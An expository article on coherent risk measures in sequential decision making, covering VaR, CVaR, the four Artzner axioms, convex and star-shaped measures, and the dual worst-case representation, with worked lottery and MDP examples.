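# Coherent risk measures in sequential decision making

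## What is a risk measure, and what does it do to a return?

A risk measure is a rule that assigns one number to an uncertain quantity, such as a bank's profit next year or the total reward a robot collects in a day. The number summarizes the possible outcomes, so that someone can compare two uncertain prospects or set a limit on one of them. A risk measure is coherent if it obeys four axioms that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed for financial positions in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. In sequential decision making, the uncertain quantity is a total that builds up as a person or program repeatedly acts and observes the result, with chance affecting every step.

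### Policies and returns

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Inventory control, one of the applications *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists, is a simple example. The state is the stock on a shop's shelf on Monday morning, and the action is the quantity the owner orders. Random demand during the week determines next Monday's stock, and the reward is the week's sales revenue minus the cost of the goods. The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

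A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. For every state it gives either one action or a probability for each action. Following a policy from a starting state produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and their total is the return:

X = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

(When the process ends after a fixed number of steps, one can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards.) The return X is a random variable. Two shopkeepers with the same opening stock and the same ordering rule can finish the year with very different totals because different customers came in. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, has mostly modelled only the expectation of X. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued for modelling the entire distribution, and noted that earlier work had modelled it for particular purposes such as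 risk-aware behaviour.

### Why the mean is so convenient

The preference for the expectation is old. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, wrote in 1957 that people fairly unanimously used "some average of the possible outcomes" as the value of a policy, a line that Bellemare (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, quoted early in a lecture. There is a good mathematical reason for the habit. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s under a policy π, which the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the state-value function. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

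V(s) = E[ R₁ + γV(S₁) | S₀ = s ]

where S₀ is the current state and S₁ the next one. The value of a state is thus the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next.

The derivation starts by splitting the return into X = R₁ + γX₁, where X₁ is the return from the next step onwards. Expectation is linear, so E[X | s] = E[R₁ | s] + γE[X₁ | s]. If we group the possible futures by next state s′, the mean of X₁ is the average of the conditional means E[X₁ | S₁ = s′] over next states. By the Markov property, each conditional mean depends only on s′, so it equals V(s′).

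A lottery illustrates the middle step. It loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6, so its mean is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40. Suppose a fair coin first sends the player to a good state, where the chance of winning is 0.9, or a bad state, where it is 0.3. The overall chance of winning is still 0.6. The mean is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 in the good state and 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 in the bad state, and the average of 85 and −5 is again 40. The overall mean can therefore be computed from the mean and probability of each state, without the rest of each state's distribution. This is generally not true of other summaries of a distribution, which causes most of the difficulty with risk in sequential problems.

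The same recursion also finds the best policy. If V* is the highest expected return attainable from each state, then

V*(s) = max over actions a of E[ R₁ + γV*(S₁) | S₀ = s, action a ]

and one can solve a problem with a last step by working backwards from the end. Notice that the reward already in hand plays no part. It adds the same constant to the expected total of every available action and so cannot change which action is best. A shopkeeper who maximises expected profit has no reason to order differently in December because November went badly.

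Large problems have too many states for a table of values, and a common alternative is to write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and to improve θ by following the gradient of the expected return. The likelihood-ratio formula for that gradient, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derives, is

∇E[X] = E[ X · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

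where the sum runs over the actions aₜ taken in the states sₜ along one run, and the gradient is with respect to θ. The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ, so a program can estimate the gradient by running its policy many times and averaging, with no model of the environment.

### What the mean leaves out

A different bet wins 50 with probability 0.99 and loses 950 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 49.5 − 9.5 = 40, the same as that of the lottery and of receiving 40 for certain, so anyone who maximises expected return is indifferent between the three. The 1% chance of losing 950 lowers the mean by only 9.5, which a small improvement in the ordinary outcomes can offset.

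Judging a gamble by its average may be acceptable for someone who faces it thousands of times, since the average is close to what that person will receive. Many decisions are not repeated that often. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), a paper on learning cautious policies, gives the example of a knee replacement. A patient will have the operation once or twice, and may care more about the spread of results from a single procedure than about the average over hundreds. Animals can care about the spread too. Bellemare's lecture also covers a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam, in which well-fed birds preferred a steady supply of food to a fifty-fifty gamble and hungry birds preferred the gamble.

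A risk measure replaces the mean with a number that can reflect such preferences. Formally, it is a function φ from random returns to real numbers. If X is a return, where higher is better, then φ(X) is its risk-adjusted value, which is also better when higher and has the same units as X. The mean and the worst possible outcome are both examples of φ. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describes the general idea as finding a "numerical surrogate" for the random quantity, and separates it from measuring how uncertain the quantity is. The standard deviation measures uncertainty, so it is zero for a certain loss of 1,000, while a sensible φ gives that loss the value −1,000.

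Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. In finance, a smaller risk ρ(X) is usually better, so φ(X) = −ρ(X). In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) introduced the name "risk-adjusted value" for the negative of their earlier risk measure, saying that the change of sign simplifies the treatment of successive risks. Other papers work with costs or losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, and give a confidence level such as 0.95 instead of the risk level α = 0.05 used for returns.

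### Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk

The two most common risk measures both describe the bad end of the distribution. Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, meaning the largest number c such that the probability of a return below c is at most α. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) calls it the most commonly used risk measure in practice. In the lottery, the probability of a return below 100 is 0.4, so VaR is 100 for any α of 0.4 or more and −50 for any smaller α. A tiny change in α near 0.4 can therefore change VaR by 150.

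VaR also does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. The bet with the rare disaster has a VaR of 50 at α = 0.05, because the chance of falling below 50 is only 1 per cent, and the VaR would still be 50 if the possible loss were 950,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this a very serious shortcoming that biases VaR toward optimism. However, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, observe that insensitivity to the extreme tail can be useful when the model of the tail is poor, because a quantile is then the more stable estimate.

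Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at level α, also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk, is the average of the worst α fraction of returns. If the return X has a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the mean of X given that X is no higher than its VaR (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025, which also treats X as a payoff to maximise). This formula fails for a discrete distribution such as the lottery. At α = 0.5 the VaR is 100, and every outcome is no higher than 100, so the conditional mean is the ordinary mean of 40. Using only the outcomes strictly below 100 gives −50, which is the average of the worst 40 per cent, not the worst half.

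The correct calculation takes exactly half of the probability, starting from the bottom. The loss of 50 fills the first 0.4. The remaining 0.1 has to come out of the 0.6 that belongs to the win:

CVaR at α = 0.5: (0.4 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100) / 0.5 = −20

At α = 0.75 the share taken from the win rises to 0.35, and

CVaR at α = 0.75: (0.4 × (−50) + 0.35 × 100) / 0.75 = 20

Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR, where an atom is a single value with positive probability. Such splitting is often needed in practice because simulations and samples always produce discrete distributions. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of six equally likely scenarios. The worst 5/12 of them amounts to two and a half scenarios, so the average over these gives the two worst a weight of 2/5 each and the third worst a weight of 1/5.

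For the lottery, CVaR = 100 − 60/α when α is at least 0.4, and −50 when α is smaller. As α increases from 0.4 to 1, CVaR rises continuously from the worst case of −50 to the mean of 40. Rockafellar, writing about costs, remarks that the mean is perhaps too "feeble" as a risk measure and that worst-case analysis is very conservative. CVaR covers the range between the two as α varies.

| Risk level α | Lottery: VaR | Lottery: CVaR | Rare disaster: VaR | Rare disaster: CVaR |
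|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −50 | −50 | 50 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 100 | −20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 36.7 |

Which bet looks safer depends on α. At α = 0.5 the bet with the rare disaster has a CVaR of 30 and looks far safer than the lottery, whose CVaR is −20 because it loses money in four cases out of ten. The order reverses below α = 0.1, and at α = 0.05 the bet with the rare disaster has a CVaR of −150, compared with −50 for the lottery. A decision maker who worries about bad outcomes in general will therefore choose differently from one who worries about catastrophes.

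### From bank capital to reinforcement learning

The theory began with the regulatory question of how much capital makes a financial position acceptable. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath started from the set of positions that a supervisor would accept and defined the risk of any other position as the smallest amount that must be added to bring it into that set, as Föllmer and Weber explain. Conversely, φ(X) is the largest amount the owner could withdraw while leaving the position acceptable. If a supervisor accepts positions whose CVaR at α = 0.5 is not negative, the holder of the lottery has to add 20. At the less strict level of α = 0.75, the holder could withdraw 20. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a talk with the same title as the 1999 paper, Heath called VaR the main tool then used to measure risk and objected that it can discourage diversification.

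Control theory had an older approach to risk, based on expected utility. Howard and Matheson described it in 1972, according to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025). Reinforcement learning researchers later also adopted the risk measures from finance. By 2011, Bäuerle and Ott had studied the CVaR of the total discounted return of an MDP. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) then extended gradient methods from a few specific measures to all coherent measures, whether applied once to the total return or step by step.

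## What do the four axioms demand?

Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed coherent risk measures from finance. A coherent measure is a function φ that satisfies four axioms. Each axiom restricts how φ may compare returns, and so how it may rank the policies that produce them. The axioms refer to outcomes, not probabilities, and an outcome ω fixes everything that chance decides. For the shopkeeper, an outcome is a complete record of the year's demand, and X(ω) is the total that a given ordering rule earns under that demand. Two ordering rules give two returns, X and Y, over the same outcomes.

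### The axioms

Monotonicity: if X(ω) ≥ Y(ω) for every outcome ω, then φ(X) ≥ φ(Y).

Under the monotonicity axiom, an ordering rule that earns at least as much as another whatever the customers do cannot have a lower value. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars. If one costs less to run in both sunshine and rain, it should not be considered riskier. Few pairs of policies can be compared this way, but the axiom covers more of them when φ is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the probability distribution of the return. A return X then has at least as high a value as a return Y if, for every threshold c, X is no more likely than Y to fall below c. This follows because the outcomes of X and Y can be paired in order from worst to best, without changing either distribution, so that X is never less than Y.

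Translation invariance: φ(X + c) = φ(X) + c for every constant c.

Adding a guaranteed bonus to a return raises its risk value by the same amount. The lottery from the previous section has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.5, so adding a guaranteed 30 raises its CVaR to 10. As with the mean, giving every policy the same guaranteed bonus cannot change which policy is best. Adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change the ranking in a task with a fixed number of steps, but if some policies finish sooner than others, it favours the slower ones.

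Positive homogeneity: φ(λX) = λφ(X) for every λ ≥ 0.

Positive homogeneity requires φ(λX) = λφ(X) for every λ ≥ 0, so decisions must be the same whether amounts are counted in pence or pounds. Setting λ = 0 gives φ(0) = 0, and translation invariance, φ(X + c) = φ(X) + c, then gives φ(c) = c, so a guaranteed amount is valued at exactly that amount. The two axioms together also give φ(r + γX₁) = r + γφ(X₁) when the next reward r is already known. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with φ in place of the expectation.

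Superadditivity: φ(X + Y) ≥ φ(X) + φ(Y).

Superadditivity requires that pooling two returns never lowers their total value. Someone who owns two shops can set a good year in one against a bad year in the other, so the pair should be worth at least as much as the two shops assessed separately. For the mean, the pooled and separate values are equal. In a sequential problem, the pooled returns can be the rewards of successive steps. Over any fixed number of steps, superadditivity and homogeneity give φ(R₁ + γR₂ + …) ≥ φ(R₁) + γφ(R₂) + …, so assessing each step separately and adding the discounted results gives a lower bound on the value of the whole.

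### Concavity and the acceptance set

Superadditivity and positive homogeneity together make φ concave. For any λ between 0 and 1,

φ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ φ(λX) + φ((1 − λ)Y) = λφ(X) + (1 − λ)φ(Y)

where the inequality is superadditivity and the equality is homogeneity. The argument also runs backwards. If φ is concave and homogeneous, then φ(X + Y) = 2φ(½X + ½Y) ≥ φ(X) + φ(Y). Many papers on MDPs, among them *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), therefore list concavity in place of superadditivity, and the resulting class of measures is the same.

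The blend λX + (1 − λ)Y is a portfolio that holds a share of each return and averages them within every outcome. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies is a different operation, and concavity guarantees nothing about it. For example, an equal blend of a sure 0 and a sure 100 is a sure 50, but a fair coin toss between them returns 0 or 100, and its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.

*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) studies players who benefit from mixing actions. The players are unsure about a game's payoffs, and each averages over all the players' random choices before applying the risk measure to the remaining uncertainty. In a two-scenario example, one of a player's actions pays 1 in the first scenario and 0 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. If the player assumes the worst probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for each scenario, either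 action alone is worth 0.3, while an even mix is worth 0.5.

Concavity makes the best decision easier to compute. Rockafellar shows that coherent measures preserve the convexity of an optimisation problem. Suppose a shopkeeper orders a quantity q for one week. For any given demand, the profit is a concave function of q, since it rises while customers buy the extra stock and falls once they stop. Monotonicity and concavity together make the risk-adjusted profit concave in q as well, which VaR does not guarantee. A search that keeps moving uphill from any starting quantity therefore ends at the best one.

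The axioms also shape the acceptance set A = {X : φ(X) ≥ 0}, the returns a supervisor would accept. Translation invariance makes φ(X) the largest amount the owner could withdraw and still have an acceptable return, and each of the other axioms gives A a geometric property. Monotonicity means that anything at least as good as an acceptable return is acceptable. Homogeneity makes A a cone, so every positive multiple of an acceptable return is acceptable. Concavity makes A convex, so any blend of acceptable returns is acceptable.

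Two equally likely outcomes are enough to draw the acceptance set A, with the return in one outcome on the horizontal axis and the return in the other on the vertical axis. Under the worst case, A is the quadrant where neither outcome is a loss. Under the mean, it is the half-plane where the two returns add up to at least zero. CVaR at α = 0.75 is two thirds of the worse return plus one third of the better one, so a bet that can lose 10 must be able to win at least 20 to be in A. This makes A a wedge that is larger than the quadrant and smaller than the half-plane.

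VaR at α = 0.5 is the better of the two returns, and its acceptance set is everything except the quadrant where both outcomes are losses. This set is not convex. A bet that loses 10 on heads and wins 1 on tails is acceptable, and so is the same bet with heads and tails swapped, but holding half of each loses 4.5 whichever way the coin lands.

### Testing the common criteria

Artzner and colleagues examined rules then used by exchanges and regulators, including quantile-based measures, and proposed a way to repair the quantile measures' failure on pooled positions. The failure occurs at a realistic risk level with two independent projects that each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise return 0. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each project is 0, because the probability of a loss is below 5 per cent. The probability that at least one project fails is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 5 per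 cent, so the VaR of the pair is −100. Superadditivity would require at least 0. A planner who maximises VaR with a fixed budget would put all of it into one project, because splitting it equally gives a VaR of −50 instead of 0.

The CVaR of one project is (0.04 × (−100) + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = −80. Both projects fail with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, and the remaining 0.0484 of the worst 5 per cent consists of single failures, so the pair has

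CVaR = (0.0016 × (−200) + 0.0484 × (−100)) / 0.05 = −103.2

which is well above −160. The inequality holds for every pair of returns, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, point out in contrasting the measure with VaR. The reason is short. Take the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for the pair. The average of X + Y over them is the average of X plus the average of Y over the same outcomes, and neither of these can be lower than the average over that return's own worst 5 per cent.

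Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is well behaved when returns are jointly normal and α is at most one half, because it then equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Rare, large losses cause its problems. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is another natural way to reflect risk, but it breaks monotonicity. A free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so it scores 1 − 3 = −2, below the 0 for having no ticket. Even if the ticket paid 1 more in each case, so that it always paid something, it would score −1. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example for the mean minus the variance. One robot controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and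 another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The second never costs less, but it scores higher (−3.4375 against −3.75) because its costs vary less.

In a sequential problem, this flaw can lead an agent to throw rewards away. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a decision maker who has been lucky early on may seek out losses later to keep the variance small. In one example, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the next step the agent can take a further reward of 1 or decline it. If the variance of the total has to be zero, the agent must take the reward after a 0 and decline it after a 1, so that the total is always 1. An agent that maximises the mean minus two standard deviations prefers the same policy, because it scores 1, while always taking the reward gives a total of 1 or 2 and scores 1.5 − 2 × 0.5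 = 0.5. No monotone measure can prefer the wasteful policy, since always taking the reward never gives a total below 1.

The standard deviation fails because it can be too large. If φ is monotone and translation-invariant with φ(0) = 0, then φ(X) is never below the worst outcome of X, so φ can't deduct more from the mean than the distance from the mean to that outcome. For the ticket that distance is 1, and the standard deviation is 3. Rockafellar shows that this bound is also sufficient, apart from a technical continuity condition. If a penalty satisfies the bound and is convex, positively homogeneous and zero only for constant returns, then the mean minus the penalty is coherent.

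The lower semideviation, E[max(0, E[X] − X)], is a penalty that respects the bound and counts only shortfalls below the mean. Gangwani and Sinha list the mean minus c times this quantity as coherent for c between 0 and 1. The ticket has a lower semideviation of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so its value is 1 − 0.9c, which is positive for every c in that range. With c = 2, the value would be −0.8.

A weighted average of coherent measures is coherent, and so is the minimum of several. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.5 gives the lottery a value of ½ × 40 + ½ × (−20) = 10. Averaging CVaRs over different levels of α gives the spectral measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles, with worse quantiles getting at least as much weight as better ones. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this class for robots and derive it by adding law invariance and comonotone additivity to the usual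 four axioms. Comonotone additivity requires φ(X + Y) = φ(X) + φ(Y) whenever X and Y rise and fall together, because combining such returns provides no hedge.

Entropic value-at-risk starts from the entropic measure, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], in which a larger β means more caution. It deducts a charge of (1/β) log(1/α) and then takes the highest value over all β > 0:

EVaR(X) = sup over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] − (1/β) log(1/α) }

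The entropic measure with a fixed β is not homogeneous. Taking the supremum over β restores homogeneity, because multiplying X by λ has the same effect as replacing β by λβ and multiplying the expression by λ.

The table below lists the properties of all these criteria. It agrees with the table in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) on the criteria they share. Majumdar and Pavone list the mean-variance criterion as violating translation invariance in their table, but it satisfies the axiom because adding a constant to a return leaves its variance unchanged.

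| Criterion | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Superadditive | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spectral measure | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus c × lower semideviation, c ≤ 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic value-at-risk | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
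| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Entropic measure, fixed β | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

A criterion can satisfy all four axioms without being sensible. Rockafellar points out that one can choose a single scenario as the best guess of the future, use the return in that scenario as the value for X, and still have a coherent measure. This measure provides no protection if the guess is wrong.

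### Large positions and convex measures

Homogeneity has attracted objections from the beginning. A fund that holds a few shares can sell them at the market price, while a fund that holds a tenth of the company may find too few buyers, so the larger position can be more than proportionally risky. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives this as Föllmer and Schied's reason for relaxing the axiom. If the acceptance set A is a cone, an acceptable position stays acceptable however much it is scaled up, which Föllmer and Weber call "questionable" from a financial point of view. Under CVaR at α = 0.75, a supervisor who approves a coin toss that loses 10 or wins 20 must also approve one that loses 10 billion or wins 20 billion.

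Someone worried about large positions cannot simply drop homogeneity and keep the other three axioms. They want φ(λX) ≤ λφ(X) for λ > 1, but superadditivity applied to n copies of X gives φ(nX) ≥ nφ(X), so both hold only if φ(nX) = nφ(X). Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) note in *Star-shaped Risk Measures* that Artzner and colleagues justified homogeneity by the first inequality, on grounds of liquidity, and that superadditivity then made it an equality.

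Föllmer and Schied, and independently Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, resolved the conflict in 2002 by dropping homogeneity and superadditivity and requiring concavity directly. Heath had made a similar proposal in 2000. A measure that is monotone, translation invariant and concave is called a convex risk measure, because the capital requirement ρ = −φ is convex. If φ(0) = 0, concavity gives the desired inequality φ(X) ≥ φ(λX)/λ for λ > 1, because X is a blend of λX, with weight 1/λ, and 0. The entropic measure is the standard example. With β = 0.1, a fair coin toss to win or lose 10 has a value of about −4.3, and a toss for 100 has a value of about −93, which is more than twenty times as bad.

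Föllmer and Weber give a further reason, unrelated to market prices. Suppose the holder of a risky position may support it with hedges as well as cash, but may buy only a limited amount of each asset. A hedge that makes a small position acceptable may be too small for a position ten times the size. The capital requirement that accounts for the hedges is then only convex, even if the supervisor starts from a coherent measure.

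A reasonable reply is that the price effect belongs in the return and not in φ. If selling ten times as many shares lowers the price, the return on the larger holding is not 10X, and a model that includes the price effect can use a coherent measure without error. An MDP can represent such effects in its rewards and transitions. Homogeneity is also useful there because programmers often rescale rewards to make training more stable. Rescaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under a coherent measure, whereas the entropic measure also requires adjusting β. Convex measures are still attractive where the modeller cannot describe what happens at large scale, but *Liquidity, risk measures, and concentration of measure* (2015) remarks that explicit use of them to quantify liquidity risk had been quite limited.

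### Is pooling always an advantage?

Convex measures still reward diversification, and some critics object to that too, for example in the case of mergers. Suppose two firms each own one of the projects above, and a regulator sets their capital by CVaR at α = 0.05. Separately they must hold 80 each, or 160 in total, but after a merger they need only 103.2. If both projects fail, the loss of 200 exceeds the capital by 40 when the firms are separate and by 96.8 when they have merged. However, the merged firm can cover a single failure in full and the separate firms cannot, so the average uncovered loss falls from 1.6 to about 0.15. A regulator who mainly fears one very large collapse may reasonably dislike this tradeoff.

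Castagnoli and colleagues argue that non-convex risk measures arise naturally when someone can choose among convex ones. A trader, for example, may be able to take a deal to any of several clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and require a deposit against losses. Each clearing house may set its deposit with a convex measure, but the trader pays the lowest deposit, and the lowest of several convex functions is generally not convex. A board that adopts the median of its experts' convex measures can also end up with a non-convex one.

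Their argument about precautions is closer to sequential decisions. Suppose a merchant can afford a flood barrier or a sprinkler system, but not both. The barrier protects stock in the cellar and the sprinklers protect stock in the attic, so stock in either place alone can have a value of 0. With stock in both places, one danger always remains, and the value of the whole is negative. Superadditivity fails although the merchant is perfectly cautious. We can avoid this conclusion by treating the precaution as an action, since the merchant then compares two policies, each with its own return, and a coherent φ can rank them. The failure appears only when φ has to value the stock and the choice of precaution in a single step.

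Castagnoli and colleagues propose keeping the inequality φ(λX) ≤ λφ(X) for λ > 1 and dropping concavity. They call the resulting measures star-shaped, a class that includes VaR and all convex measures with φ(0) = 0, and prove that every star-shaped measure is the pointwise maximum of a family of concave ones. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, goes further and considers only monotonicity and translation invariance essential to risk-aware behaviour. It treats concavity as a convenient guarantee of risk aversion, which a risk-seeking agent does not need.

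Majumdar and Pavone generally favour superadditivity but have doubts about it for low-level control. They describe a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of two parts, one for how far its torso leans and one for how far its gaze strays from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the separate values φ(X) and φ(Y) refer to, and they leave open whether such tasks need a different axiom. For high-level decisions, such as sending out two robots where one can make up for the other's failure, they think it sensible to reward diversification. The mathematical consequences of superadditivity do not depend on whether the parts can occur separately, so a designer who wants concavity for optimisation can adopt the axiom for that reason alone.

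### When the reward is not money

Translation invariance assumes that a sure unit of reward can meaningfully be added. In finance the unit is cash, and φ(X) is an amount that someone could withdraw. Majumdar and Pavone give φ(X) the same meaning for robots through a preliminary axiom that requires costs to be expressed in money. They then imagine a government agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit, −φ(X), large enough to cover accidents, repairs and other costs. A known toll of 50 on the robot's route should raise the deposit by 50, and a change of currency should convert it at the exchange rate. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one for the highest possible cost.

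Many reward functions in reinforcement learning are not monetary. Designers pick numbers that produce good behaviour, but the value of a coherent risk measure depends on the sizes of the differences between them. Suppose a delivery robot scores 0 for a lost parcel, 4 for a late one and 10 for one on time. Policy A always delivers late. Policy B delivers on time with probability 0.75 and otherwise loses the parcel. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of A is 4 and that of B is (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.5 = 5, so B is better. If a late parcel scored 6, A would be better, even though the order of the three results is unchanged. This makes α hard to interpret on its own, because the scores already contain part of the attitude to risk. With monetary costs, the refund for a late parcel and the price of a lost one settle the scale, but someone must then put a price on a crash that injures a person.

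Even when outcomes are in money, the value of a sure amount depends on when it arrives. Föllmer and Weber assume that all positions are already discounted at the risk-free interest rate, so adding m today lowers the capital requirement by exactly m. In an MDP, the fixed discount factor γ plays the same role, so a guaranteed reward of c in t steps adds γᵗc to the value of every policy. If interest rates vary, a promise of 100 next year has no fixed value today. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) describes a weaker axiom for this case, cash subadditivity, under which a sure bonus of m lowers the capital requirement by at most m.

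## Why is a coherent measure always a worst case?

The four axioms never mention probabilities, yet every measure that satisfies them is the lowest of a set of means. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and write E_q[X] for the mean of X when each outcome ω has probability q(ω). Then φ is coherent if and only if there is a closed convex set U of probability distributions such that

φ(X) = min over q in U of E_q[X]

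A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of two of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary. U is usually called the risk envelope of φ.

The lottery that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6 has only two outcomes, so its envelope is a range of loss probabilities. For CVaR at α = 0.75, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.533. The mean falls as the loss becomes more likely, so the minimum is at 0.533, where the mean is 0.533 × (−50) + 0.467 × 100 = 20. This equals the average of the worst three quarters of returns.

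### The proof

The converse, that every worst case is a coherent measure, has a short proof. Let φ(X) be the lowest mean of the return X over any set U of distributions. Monotonicity holds because probabilities are never negative, and translation invariance holds because they add up to 1. Multiplying X by λ ≥ 0 multiplies every mean by λ, which gives homogeneity. For superadditivity, let q be the distribution in U that gives X + Y its lowest mean. Then φ(X + Y) = E_q[X] + E_q[Y], which is at least φ(X) + φ(Y) because φ(X) and φ(Y) are the lowest means of X and Y over U.

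The other direction constructs U from a φ that satisfies the axioms. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, builds it from the acceptance set A, the set of returns X with φ(X) ≥ 0. U contains every distribution q under which all the returns in A have a mean of at least 0. By translation invariance, X − φ(X) has value 0, so it belongs to A. Every q in U then gives it a mean of at least 0, so E_q[X] ≥ φ(X).

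It remains to find a q in U whose mean comes as close to φ(X) as we like. For a small ε > 0, the return Z = X − φ(X) − ε has value −ε and lies outside A. Superadditivity and homogeneity make A convex. It is also closed, because monotonicity and translation invariance imply that changing a return by at most δ in every outcome changes φ by at most δ. A flat surface, or hyperplane, can always separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. In this case, there are weights w(ω) and a constant c such that

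Σ w(ω)Y(ω) ≥ c for every Y in A, and Σ w(ω)Z(ω) < c

Since A contains the return 0, c is at most 0, and the weighted sum for Z is negative. No return in A has a negative weighted sum. If one did, a large enough multiple of it would have a sum below c, and that multiple would also be in A because A is a cone.

A return that equals 1 in one outcome and 0 in all others belongs to A by monotonicity, so no weight is negative. The weights are not all 0, because the weighted sum for Z is negative. Dividing them by their total therefore gives a distribution q, which belongs to U. The mean of Z under q is negative, so E_q[X] < φ(X) + ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and U is closed and bounded, the lowest mean over U equals φ(X).

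With two equally likely outcomes, each q in U defines a half-plane of returns whose mean under q is at least 0, and A is the intersection of these half-planes. For CVaR at α = 0.75, the extreme members of U are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and their half-planes intersect in the wedge described earlier.

Without monotonicity, the weights can be negative. The free ticket pays 10 with probability 0.1, so its mean minus its standard deviation is 1 − 3 = −2. This is the same as putting a weight of 1.2 on losing and −0.2 on winning, so a larger prize would lower the ticket's value.

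Without homogeneity, A need not be a cone, c can be negative, and a penalty appears. A convex measure has the form

φ(X) = min over q of { E_q[X] + a(q) }

where the penalty a(q) depends on the distribution. Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions as plausible models that the penalty takes "more or less seriously". For the entropic measure the penalty is 1/β times the relative entropy of q from the original distribution p,

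KL(q‖p) = Σ q(ω) log(q(ω)/p(ω))

which is 0 when q = p and grows as the two move apart. For a coherent measure the penalty is 0 inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

### Where the theorem came from

Artzner and colleagues proved the theorem for finitely many outcomes in their 1999 paper, and presented it as showing that every coherent measure can be expressed as a scenario-based method. One such method is SPAN, which futures exchanges use to set deposits and which takes the largest loss over a fixed list of market scenarios. Peter Huber's 1981 book *Robust Statistics* already contained the same mathematical result, stated for upper and lower expectations without reference to finance.

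Delbaen extended the theorem to general probability spaces, which an MDP needs if it runs forever or has continuous rewards. The four axioms alone are then not quite enough. For example, suppose the outcomes are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ(X) be the limit inferior of X(1), X(2), X(3), …, which is roughly the lowest level the sequence keeps returning to. This φ satisfies all four axioms, and it assigns the value 1 to a return that equals 1 when the outcome is above k and 0 otherwise, however large k is. But under any ordinary distribution, the probability of an outcome above k shrinks to 0 as k grows, so the lowest mean over a set of such distributions could not stay at 1.

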